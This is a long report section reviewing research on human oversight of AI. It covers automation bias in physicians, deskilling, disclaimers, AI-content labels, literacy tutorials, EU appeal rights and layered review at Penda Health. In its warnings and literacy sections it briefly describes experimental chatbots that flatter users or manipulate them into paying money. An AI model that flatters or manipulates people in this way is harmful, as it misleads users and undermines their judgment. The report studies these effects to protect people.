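*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that 58 of these trained physicians completed. All of them could use conventional resources, and a randomly chosen half could also consult a language model. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, and the two groups took about the same time. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. In its announcement of the trial's publication in *Nature Health*, the university (LUMS) says that physicians beat the model in 31% of cases,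 and that these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed.

This trial measures how much the model helps trained physicians. It can't measure how much the training helps, because both groups had it. Physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4 in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but the course may not explain the difference. The two trials used different models, and physicians without GPT-4 in the Goh trial had a median score of 74%, which left far less room for improvement than the 42.6% in this trial.

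The same group then tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed the 20-hour course. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop was about 28 points per case. About 70% of participants in each group chose to use ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

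These physicians evidently remained vulnerable to errors in the advice after twenty hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained physicians, who might have lost 14 points or 30. To find out, researchers would have to train a random half of their physicians, then plant errors in the advice given to a random half of each group. The protective effect of the training would be how much less the errors lowered trained physicians' scores than untrained physicians' scores.

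The 14-point difference is also between wrong advice and right advice, not between wrong advice and no advice, and some physicians would have missed the diagnosis on their own. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians conduct 260 consultations with virtual patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who could not see it still reached that diagnosis on their own 38.8% of the time. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

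### What large training programmes measure

These trials recorded what people did with AI, but large training programmes tend to advertise how many people they reach. That number doesn't show whether graduates catch more errors at work. In 2025, OpenAI aimed to certify 10 million Americans by 2030, and Microsoft aimed to help 20 million people earn AI credentials within two years. The British government and a group of technology companies promised AI training for 7.5 million workers by 2030, and later raised the figure to 10 million.

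Training specialists often evaluate courses with a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959. It separates four outcomes: whether people liked the course, whether they learned its content, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results. A certificate with an exam is evidence of learning, but it does not show whether people behave differently at work. Physicians who follow an AI's wrong diagnosis despite their training might well pass an exam question about automation bias.

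Surveys can't replace observing how well people handle AI. In the French school, students' answers about their attitudes to AI and their own thinking habits did not reliably predict how they treated poor prompts or how well they scored. Researchers still use such surveys because they are cheap. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of clinical rotations with AI tools and measured their AI literacy and critical thinking by self-report.

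To see whether workplace cybersecurity training changed behaviour, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months and recorded who fell for them. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. When the researchers showed a lesson to people who clicked, the failure rate was only 1.7% lower than without lessons.

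An employer could test an AI course in much the same way. Staff would review a batch of outputs, some of them wrong, before the course and again a few months later, and the employer would count both the errors they caught and the right answers they rejected. The Lahore test took 75 minutes, so this is a reasonable demand for a 20-hour course.

### Losing skills to automation

A well-trained worker can still lose the skills the training relied on, because the AI now does the work. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" traces this loss of practice to how designers divide the work. They automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, including taking over in an emergency. An operator who seldom controls the plant by hand also knows less about what it is doing at any moment. But the operator has to take over when the plant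 is behaving abnormally, and controlling it then takes more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also saw that the problem can stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually. The next generation will not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

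The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from a study of 19 doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before starting to use software that highlights suspicious growths. The study compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

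Three months is a very short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, and a before-and-after comparison does not rule out other causes. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors may have been busier in the second, when the centres performed another 734 colonoscopies with the software, for a total of 1,382. Or doctors used to an on-screen prompt may have searched less carefully when it was missing. That would harm patients as much as a lost skill would, but a reminder might fix it, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

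A four-week study at MIT had a similar result with news. Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 67 people to judge whether headlines with pictures were real or fake, and to discuss their judgments with a chatbot. Accuracy rose by about 21% on average while people had the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by about 15%. The researchers compared people with their own earlier scores, so boredom or harder items could account for part of the decline. Even so, the discussions do not seem to have taught people to recognise fake news.

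People who use AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, rather than answers, largely avoided this harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same concern about doctors in training, though the warnings it cites about accepting answers too soon come from opinion pieces and surveys.

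Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people miss doing long division by hand, and a patient does not need a doctor who can manage without AI if the AI is always available and always better. But an employer who relies on people to review an AI's work can't treat the skills needed for that review as obsolete. In the invented clinic, the doctors' review barely improved on a model that was right 90% of the time. If years of relying on the model reduced the share of its wrong answers that they could correct from 30% to 20%, final accuracy would be 89.3%, lower than the model's accuracy without review.

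### Practice without AI and rotation

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of.

Practice has to include the thinking as well as the hands-on part. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. For the clinic's doctors, the equivalent would be working out a dose from the patient's record, which takes longer than reading the model's dose and agreeing that it looks reasonable.

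If the AI helps, patients get worse care when doctors practice without it. If a hospital with results like those in the colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes switched the software off one day a week, its doctors would find growths in about 14 fewer of every 100 patients that day. Practicing on recorded cases with known answers avoids this harm and lets doctors find out immediately how they did.

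Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's also gives them daily practice, and the patient still gets the AI's help. This did not make physicians more accurate in the heart-sound trial, but one experiment with 40 recordings can't show whether the habit preserves a skill over several years.

Rotation, in which staff alternate between reviewing AI output and doing the work themselves, might protect attention as well as skill. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. EU aviation security rules normally limit airport staff to about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray review. A large hospital could rotate its radiologists in a similar way, but a clinic with two doctors would have little room to do so. Any estimate of how much rotation would prevent deskilling is mostly guesswork.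 Rotation would at least let a hospital detect deskilling, by recording assisted and unassisted work separately and checking whether the unassisted results get worse.

### Planted errors as practice

Airports also plant errors. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who raise the alarm learn at once that the threat was artificial, and those who let the bag through learn that they missed it. This lets the airport record each screener's catch rate and gives screeners practice at finding things that almost never turn up.

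People miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for particular objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In later experiments, several attempts to fix this failed, but it helped to interrupt the search with short bursts in which the objects were common and people received full feedback. People kept performing better after the objects became rare again and the feedback stopped.

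However, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that rarity mostly affects how readily people say they have seen something, and has little effect on how well they can see it. Retraining made people more willing to say yes. Planted errors might likewise make reviewers reject more of an AI's answers, including correct ones, and the Estonian text seems to have made people reject more correct answers. That is worthwhile when a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm wastes a minute, but not when errors are mild and each false alarm delays a patient's treatment.

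To teach doctors to tell right answers from wrong ones, the clinic would have to choose its planted errors well. It could plant ordinary adult doses for patients with weak kidneys, then show any doctor who accepted one the test result they had overlooked. This would resemble what Mozannar and colleagues did with road photos. Planting doses ten times too high would mainly train doctors to catch errors that the filter already stops. The clinic would also have to count the right answers that doctors reject, and the software would have to withdraw every planted dose before it could reach a pharmacy.

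People also have to take in the feedback. The fake emails at UC San Diego Health were planted errors too, and some people who clicked were shown a lesson immediately, but they usually spent a minute or less on it. A conversation with a colleague about a missed kidney result would be harder to skip.

Planting errors in a doctor's daily work is a slow way to measure how many the doctor catches. If a doctor reviews 50 doses a day and one is a planted error, the clinic would need about 100 working days to estimate the doctor's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. A session on recorded cases, in which errors are common, could produce the same estimate in an afternoon, but doctors who know they are being tested will probably catch more errors than they do in routine work.

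## Warnings, public education and appeals for everyday users and people affected by AI

Most people who use a chatbot never take a course on it, and many people affected by an AI system don't know that it exists. The clinic can train its doctors and test them with planted errors, but its patients, or a parent who asks a chatbot about a child's rash, have less to rely on: a warning under the chat box, a label on a picture, some public education and, in some cases, a right to complain.

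### Warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes

A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." warns users that any answer may be wrong but doesn't identify which ones are. A user who followed it would check every important answer elsewhere, which removes much of the reason for asking a chatbot.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this wording on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three cases that each fitted two diseases, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other disease was correct. They changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. But students rarely followed ChatGPT even without the warning, so it had little to prevent, and the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Because both diseases were defensible answers, the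 trial also couldn't test whether the warning helps people tell good advice from bad.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested whether a reminder to verify AI advice helps people judge when to follow it. In the experiment, 400 people answered logic questions and estimated how many objects were in a picture. They could revise their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4o, half of it bad. For one group, each piece of advice ended with the reminder. On the logic questions, this group followed more of the good advice and less of the bad than people who saw no reminder, but they did not get significantly more answers right. The reminder did not improve how people used the advice when estimating. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, and the researchers warn that people who see such a message every day may learn to ignore it.

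Some chatbots also flatter their users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" made no detectable difference. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered people's trust in it and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. These banners did not reliably make people less sure they had been right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

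Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without weakening its influence, but their results do not rule out some weakening. With the explicit banners, people's belief that they had been right was 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations lower. These differences could be due to chance, but they are not much smaller than some of the effects on trust, and a true fall of nearly 0.2 remains possible. A banner is so easy to add that even a small benefit might justify it, but a developer that knows its model flatters people should fix the model.

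Customers may be even less inclined to check a chatbot on a company's own website, since they can reasonably assume that the company stands behind its answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies relevant to such chatbots. Nearly all the studies measured whether people acted on an answer, but they often didn't measure whether people doubted or checked it. General warnings are among the easiest measures for a company to add, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as AI search and quizzes, because studies of real company chatbots are rare.

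The review also discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that shows how little a company can expect customers to "check important info". After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but another page of the same website correctly stated that customers could not. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate him and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own answers. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

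### Whether chatbots still give medical warnings

Disclaimers might matter most for health questions. In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy research group, 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a health professional, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026).

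Explicit medical disclaimers had almost disappeared from generative AI models' answers by 2025. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions. A statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. On questions about drug safety and interactions, even the 2022 model included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of answers.

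That study did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and such advice is still common. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. By their count, 85% advised the user to consult a professional, and 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified. Human coders who checked a sample found the advice to consult someone in 74% of answers. The disclaimer appeared in under 2% of answers from 21 of the models, but in 91% of those from Qwen 3.5 Plus. Both studies queried the models directly, so neither counted the fixed notice that an app may show beneath every chat.

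"See a professional" is more useful than "I am not a doctor" because people can act on it. But Flathers and colleagues found it in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, and people can't use advice that appears in nearly every answer to judge which problems are urgent. Chatbots can also judge urgency poorly. *CARE-Bench* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries, including Brazil and Pakistan. Among 128 conversations that the researchers sorted by type of risk, 56 lacked a referral the user needed.

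Caution can also leave patients with less information. Only one drug, lisdexamfetamine, has US approval for binge-eating disorder. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 92% of answers included the drug when a clinician described a patient with the disorder and asked what the model would recommend. When patients described themselves and asked the same question, the share was 18%, but it rose to 79% when they asked specifically about medication. Teaching patients to ask about each kind of treatment could therefore help them more than another disclaimer.

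Such a lesson would have to address how people use chatbots as well as the wrong answers chatbots give. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used their usual resources. Participants would not have learned which symptoms to mention from a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes.

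### Labels on AI-made content

Labels that identify AI-made pictures and text could help readers discount a fake photograph, but they are a poor guide to truth, since an AI-written summary can be accurate and a genuine photograph can have a false caption. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether a person or an AI had written them. This happened with both true and false headlines, so the labels didn't help readers tell them apart.

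People can believe an AI label and still find the message convincing. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy. Nearly everyone who saw an authorship label believed it, but labeling the arguments as AI-written did not make them significantly less persuasive. This does not necessarily mean the labels failed, since an argument's quality does not depend on who wrote it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites similar results for social media, where labels on synthetic posts changed beliefs about whether AI was involved but had little effect on engagement. It also cites a study of news articles edited by a language model, in which disclosing the AI editing slightly raised readers' trust.

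Labels can also affect how much people trust unlabelled content. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. AI labels may have a similar effect, even though they don't indicate whether content is true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures on a website are AI-made and 150 of those are labelled. Of the 850 unlabelled pictures, 50 are AI-made, which is about one in 17, compared with one in five of all the pictures. A missing label is therefore some evidence that a picture is genuine. But the 50 unlabelled AI pictures probably include the most harmful ones, because people who want to deceive others have a reason to remove the label.

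Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required several such notices since August 2026. Developers must ensure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-made content in a form that software can detect. The European Parliament and Council gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Readers can't see the marks, so they depend on a website or browser to detect them and display a label.

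Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Human review is a reasonable substitute for telling the reader if the editor checks the facts, but not if the editor only skims the text.

### Teaching the public how AI persuades

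Unlike a label on a single item, education is supposed to help people with whatever they meet next. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate model answers to questions, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and learn to use emotional appeals.

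The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots: one that asked for a charity donation, one that tried to get money by any means, or one that promoted certain hotels. Participants knew they would not lose real money. Those who had taken the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 on a ten-question scale, compared with 51.4 for those who had watched the video. Their odds of giving in to the chatbot were 42% lower.

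In the control group, 32.4% paid the chatbot that sought money by any means. If the overall reduction applied to that chatbot, the figure would fall to about 22%, though it could be anywhere from 14% to just under 32%. The tutorial also seems to have made people resist giving to the charity. Fan and colleagues point to signs of discernment, such as larger gifts to the charity and smaller payments to the manipulative chatbot. These comparisons are weak evidence because they include only people whom the chatbots had persuaded to pay.

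The tutorial raised literacy, but that did not explain why people became harder to persuade. People who rated their literacy higher were no more resistant, and trust in AI fell about equally in both groups. The tutorial discussed persuasion directly, so it may have worked by putting people on their guard against it. The test followed immediately, and nobody yet knows whether the effect would last a month.

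A shorter lesson may be enough. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which brief warnings reduced the effect of AI political persuasion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was about 2 points on the attitude scale. Without a warning, people moved about 8 points on average, so "cut by half" may overstate the benefit, though that average is very uncertain.

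These warnings reduced persuasion, which helps people only when the argument is bad. The banners about flattery had no reliable effect on persuasion. People may find it easier to doubt a political argument than a compliment, but the wording and the tasks also differed.

The idea of warning people in advance comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. He reasoned that, as with vaccination, exposure to a weak version of a misleading argument should make the full version easier to resist. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the theory to AI, arguing that people need to experience AI failures, not only read about them. It cites a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. The videos improved viewers' ability to recognise such techniques by about 5%, though recognising a technique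 is easier than resisting it.

Advance warnings can fail if they discredit only the source of a false claim. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried to lower people's trust in AI-generated information before they read a false claim. Blanchard and colleagues report that people trusted AI less in general, but the false claim influenced their reasoning about as much as before.

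### Resources for parents and teachers

Parents can be indirect users of a chatbot that only their child talks to. In a 2024 report by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, only 37% of parents whose teenagers said they had used generative AI thought their child had. Parents who don't know their child uses a chatbot can't ask about it or change its settings. Common Sense Media also publishes risk ratings that list the AI products it considers unsuitable for children, so parents who read them can at least choose between products or start a conversation with their child.

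The European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have developed an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary school teachers. It describes what pupils should learn about using, creating with, managing and designing AI, and the European Parliament and Council suggest that governments draw on it. The framework helps teachers plan lessons, but someone still has to turn it into exercises like those in the French workshop. Research on these materials provides little evidence on whether a child who gets bad advice from a chatbot recognises it or tells an adult, which is the outcome that matters most to a parent.

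### Notice, explanation and human review

When a bank, employer or agency refuses someone, that person can start a review that nobody else has ordered. To do so, they usually need to know that AI was involved, learn what the decision was based on, and reach someone who can change it. Different provisions of EU law cover these steps.

| Provision | What the person gets | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
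| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that they are talking to an AI system, and disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-written text | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that a listed high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
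| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, with a right in many cases to human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the result | Since 25 May 2018 |

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act yet. The European Parliament and Council did not include Article 86 when they postponed the high-risk duties. But it covers only decisions based on systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the rules that classify those systems don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market may also limit the right. Article 86 does not entitle people to a new decision.

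Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to human intervention only when a decision is fully automated. If a loan officer genuinely reviews the system's recommendation, the applicant can't use Article 22 to demand another review. That makes sense if the officer's review was good, but an applicant whose officer missed an error has to rely on the bank's ordinary complaints procedure.

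The clinic's patient has none of these rights. The patient never talks to the model, so Article 50 does not require a notice. Articles 26(11) and 86 exclude systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Article 22 does not apply because a doctor makes the final decision. Medical law may still require the doctor to discuss the treatment, but the AI Act does not give the patient a right to know that a model suggested the dose.

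A useful explanation of an automated decision helps the person affected spot a mistake. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, an applicant who learns that a lower recorded debt would have led to approval knows to check whether the debt was recorded correctly.

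### How often people appeal and win

Few wrong decisions reach an appeal. Suppose a lender's system wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people. Half of them learn that they can object, a tenth of those object, and reviewers correct 80% of the cases they see. Appeals would then correct 40 refusals. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 50, while doubling the number of people who object would raise it to 80. In this example, a clear notice and a simple form would correct more refusals than a better appeals panel.

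There are few figures on how often Europeans use their rights to an explanation or human intervention. American health insurance has better data, but it covers all denials, whether or not AI was involved. KFF reported that in 2023 people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers reversed 44% of the denials appealed. That year, insurers in Medicare Advantage, which offers private plans mainly to people over 65, denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

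People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that four-fifths of all the denials were wrong. Appeals overturned about 306,000 denials, but if one in five of the denials that nobody appealed was also wrong, about 565,000 patients went without treatment they should have received.

A 2023 lawsuit alleges that the insurer UnitedHealth used an AI model called nH Predict to end payment for nursing care too early. The plaintiffs also allege that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. If the allegations are right, a company could save money with an inaccurate system even if it lost nearly every appeal.

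### What people affected by AI can contribute

The case against educating indirect users is that they can't do much with what they learn. The clinic's patient can't see the model's answer, can't refuse the model without changing clinics, and doesn't know enough medicine to check a dose. A lesson on how language models predict text would change none of this. It might even do harm if it made patients reject correct prescriptions, as the Estonian pupils rejected correct answers.

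This is a good argument against teaching patients about language models in general, but a weaker one against telling them that a model helped choose their dose, what information it used and whom to ask about it. Even a patient who can't check the dose may notice that the record leaves out their kidney disease.

Complaints can also expose errors that affect many people at once. In August 2020, after the British government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers' estimates. Students who could compare the results with their own schoolwork protested, and the authorities abandoned the model's grades four days after publishing them.

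In Australia, people complained for years about Robodebt, a scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically from averaged income figures. The complaints were widely known by early 2017, but the government kept relying on income averaging alone until November 2019, when it also conceded a court case. Robodebt was not AI in the modern sense, but it shows that complaints help only if someone has the power and the will to act on them.

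Complaints are also a biased sample of a system's errors. Borrowers rarely object to a loan they should not have received, and students rarely report a mark that is too high. Rejected job applicants, like recruiters who review one case at a time, are unlikely to detect discrimination. People with little time or confidence probably complain less. Deployers therefore also need to check a random sample of decisions to find errors that people don't report.

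The person who handles a complaint may also defer to the system, particularly if the screen shows its score before the applicant's letter.

There is little evidence on indirect users, because most experiments on warnings, labels and tutorials tested people who were using a chatbot or reading a post. These experiments do not show whether telling job applicants about the use of AI leads them to appeal, or whether appeals correct the right decisions. Employers that have to send notices under Article 26(11) from December 2027 could test this by randomly assigning applicants to receive either a bare notice or one that lists the data used and includes a correction form. They could then compare how many applicants in each group objected and how many objections were justified.

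## Services that combine technical safeguards, human review and education

When a loan applicant appeals a mistaken rejection, the bank's software and its loan officer have already missed the mistake. Each layer stops some errors, and multiplying the layers' miss rates estimates the share that gets past all of them. This estimate is too low if the layers tend to miss the same errors.

### The arithmetic of layers

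Suppose a filter misses 10% of wrong answers, a reviewer misses 20% and the affected person misses 50%. If the misses are independent, 1% of wrong answers get through all three checks (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01). But the reviewer sees only what the filter let past. If those errors look so plausible that the reviewer misses 80% of them, 4% get through (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.04).

A reviewer can miss 20% of wrong answers in a test but 80% in the real service, because the service's filter removes the obvious errors first. For example, a system might produce 1,000 wrong answers, of which 900 are obvious and 100 are plausible. In a test on all 1,000, the reviewer misses 120 of the obvious answers and 80 of the plausible ones, which is 20% overall. In the service, the filter stops all the obvious answers, so the reviewer sees only the 100 plausible ones and misses 80 of them. A course that taught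 the reviewer to catch every obvious error would cut the miss rate in the test from 20% to 8%, but it wouldn't protect users any further because the filter already stops those errors.

Layers can also miss the same problems because they lack the same information. If a hospital never sent the clinic a patient's kidney results, neither the filter nor the doctor can use them. Two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and people may read less carefully when they know software has already checked. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's testers were least likely to stop the dangerous commands that its automated check had missed.

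At worst, everyone misses the same errors, and the full 10% that get past the filter reach the patient. But a layer can also catch more of these errors than it would if the layers failed independently. A patient who remembers the hospital's warning about their kidneys may catch an error that both the software and the doctor missed, even if they would miss most others.

### Penda Health's AI Consult

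Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who study for three years and then work under supervision for one. In its AI Consult system, the clinician makes the decisions and a language model checks them, which reverses the usual order of review. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reads the notes and returns a colour each time the clinician finishes a part of the patient's record. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can keep their original decision.

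In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version checks every visit, which risks showing too many alerts. In testing, red warnings about missing details of patients' histories appeared so often that Penda relaxed the threshold.

In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians access to the alerts. For the others, the model ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts that nobody saw. Physicians who did not know about the tool then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits.

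In the first month of the roll-out, clinicians received initial training but little follow-up. Penda then found that they were leaving many red alerts unresolved and began to promote the tool actively. Respected colleagues and branch managers coached clinicians, who also learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'.

| | Passive roll-out | Active roll-out |
|---|---|---|
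| Visits ending with a red alert, clinicians who saw alerts | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Visits ending with a red alert, shadow mode | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Coaching is a likely reason for the improvement, but not the only possible one. Penda also made the software faster during the first month, and clinicians had more practice with it by the second. The difference between the two reductions in treatment errors could also be due to chance.

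Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. Among those who saw them, the share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts did not improve in the same way, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had stopped engaging with the tool.

Many errors remained even with the alerts. The reported figures imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the alerts and 49% with them. Physicians found a treatment error even in 34% of the visits where the last check of the treatment was green. They often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error, so some of these errors are differences of opinion. They also judged only the written record, so better notes could be mistaken for better care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

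Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a trial to test whether patients benefited. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. The two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

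The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. An expert panel did judge the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI Consult. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably learned from the tool during the earlier roll-out, which would make its effect look smaller.

The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts suggests that some of the potential benefit was lost because clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. The panel considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 72%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it provides little evidence of what AI Consult could achieve with the coaching that Penda had used earlier. Following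 every alert would not have been safe, because the panel judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of cases.

When the combination works, the model and the clinician contribute different things. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credits AI Consult, which could check her notes but couldn't examine the infant, with helping her find something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect.

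### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, the Swedish study of over 100,000 women that Sánchez describes, tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need two readers. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so every examination was read by at least one radiologist. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

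| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
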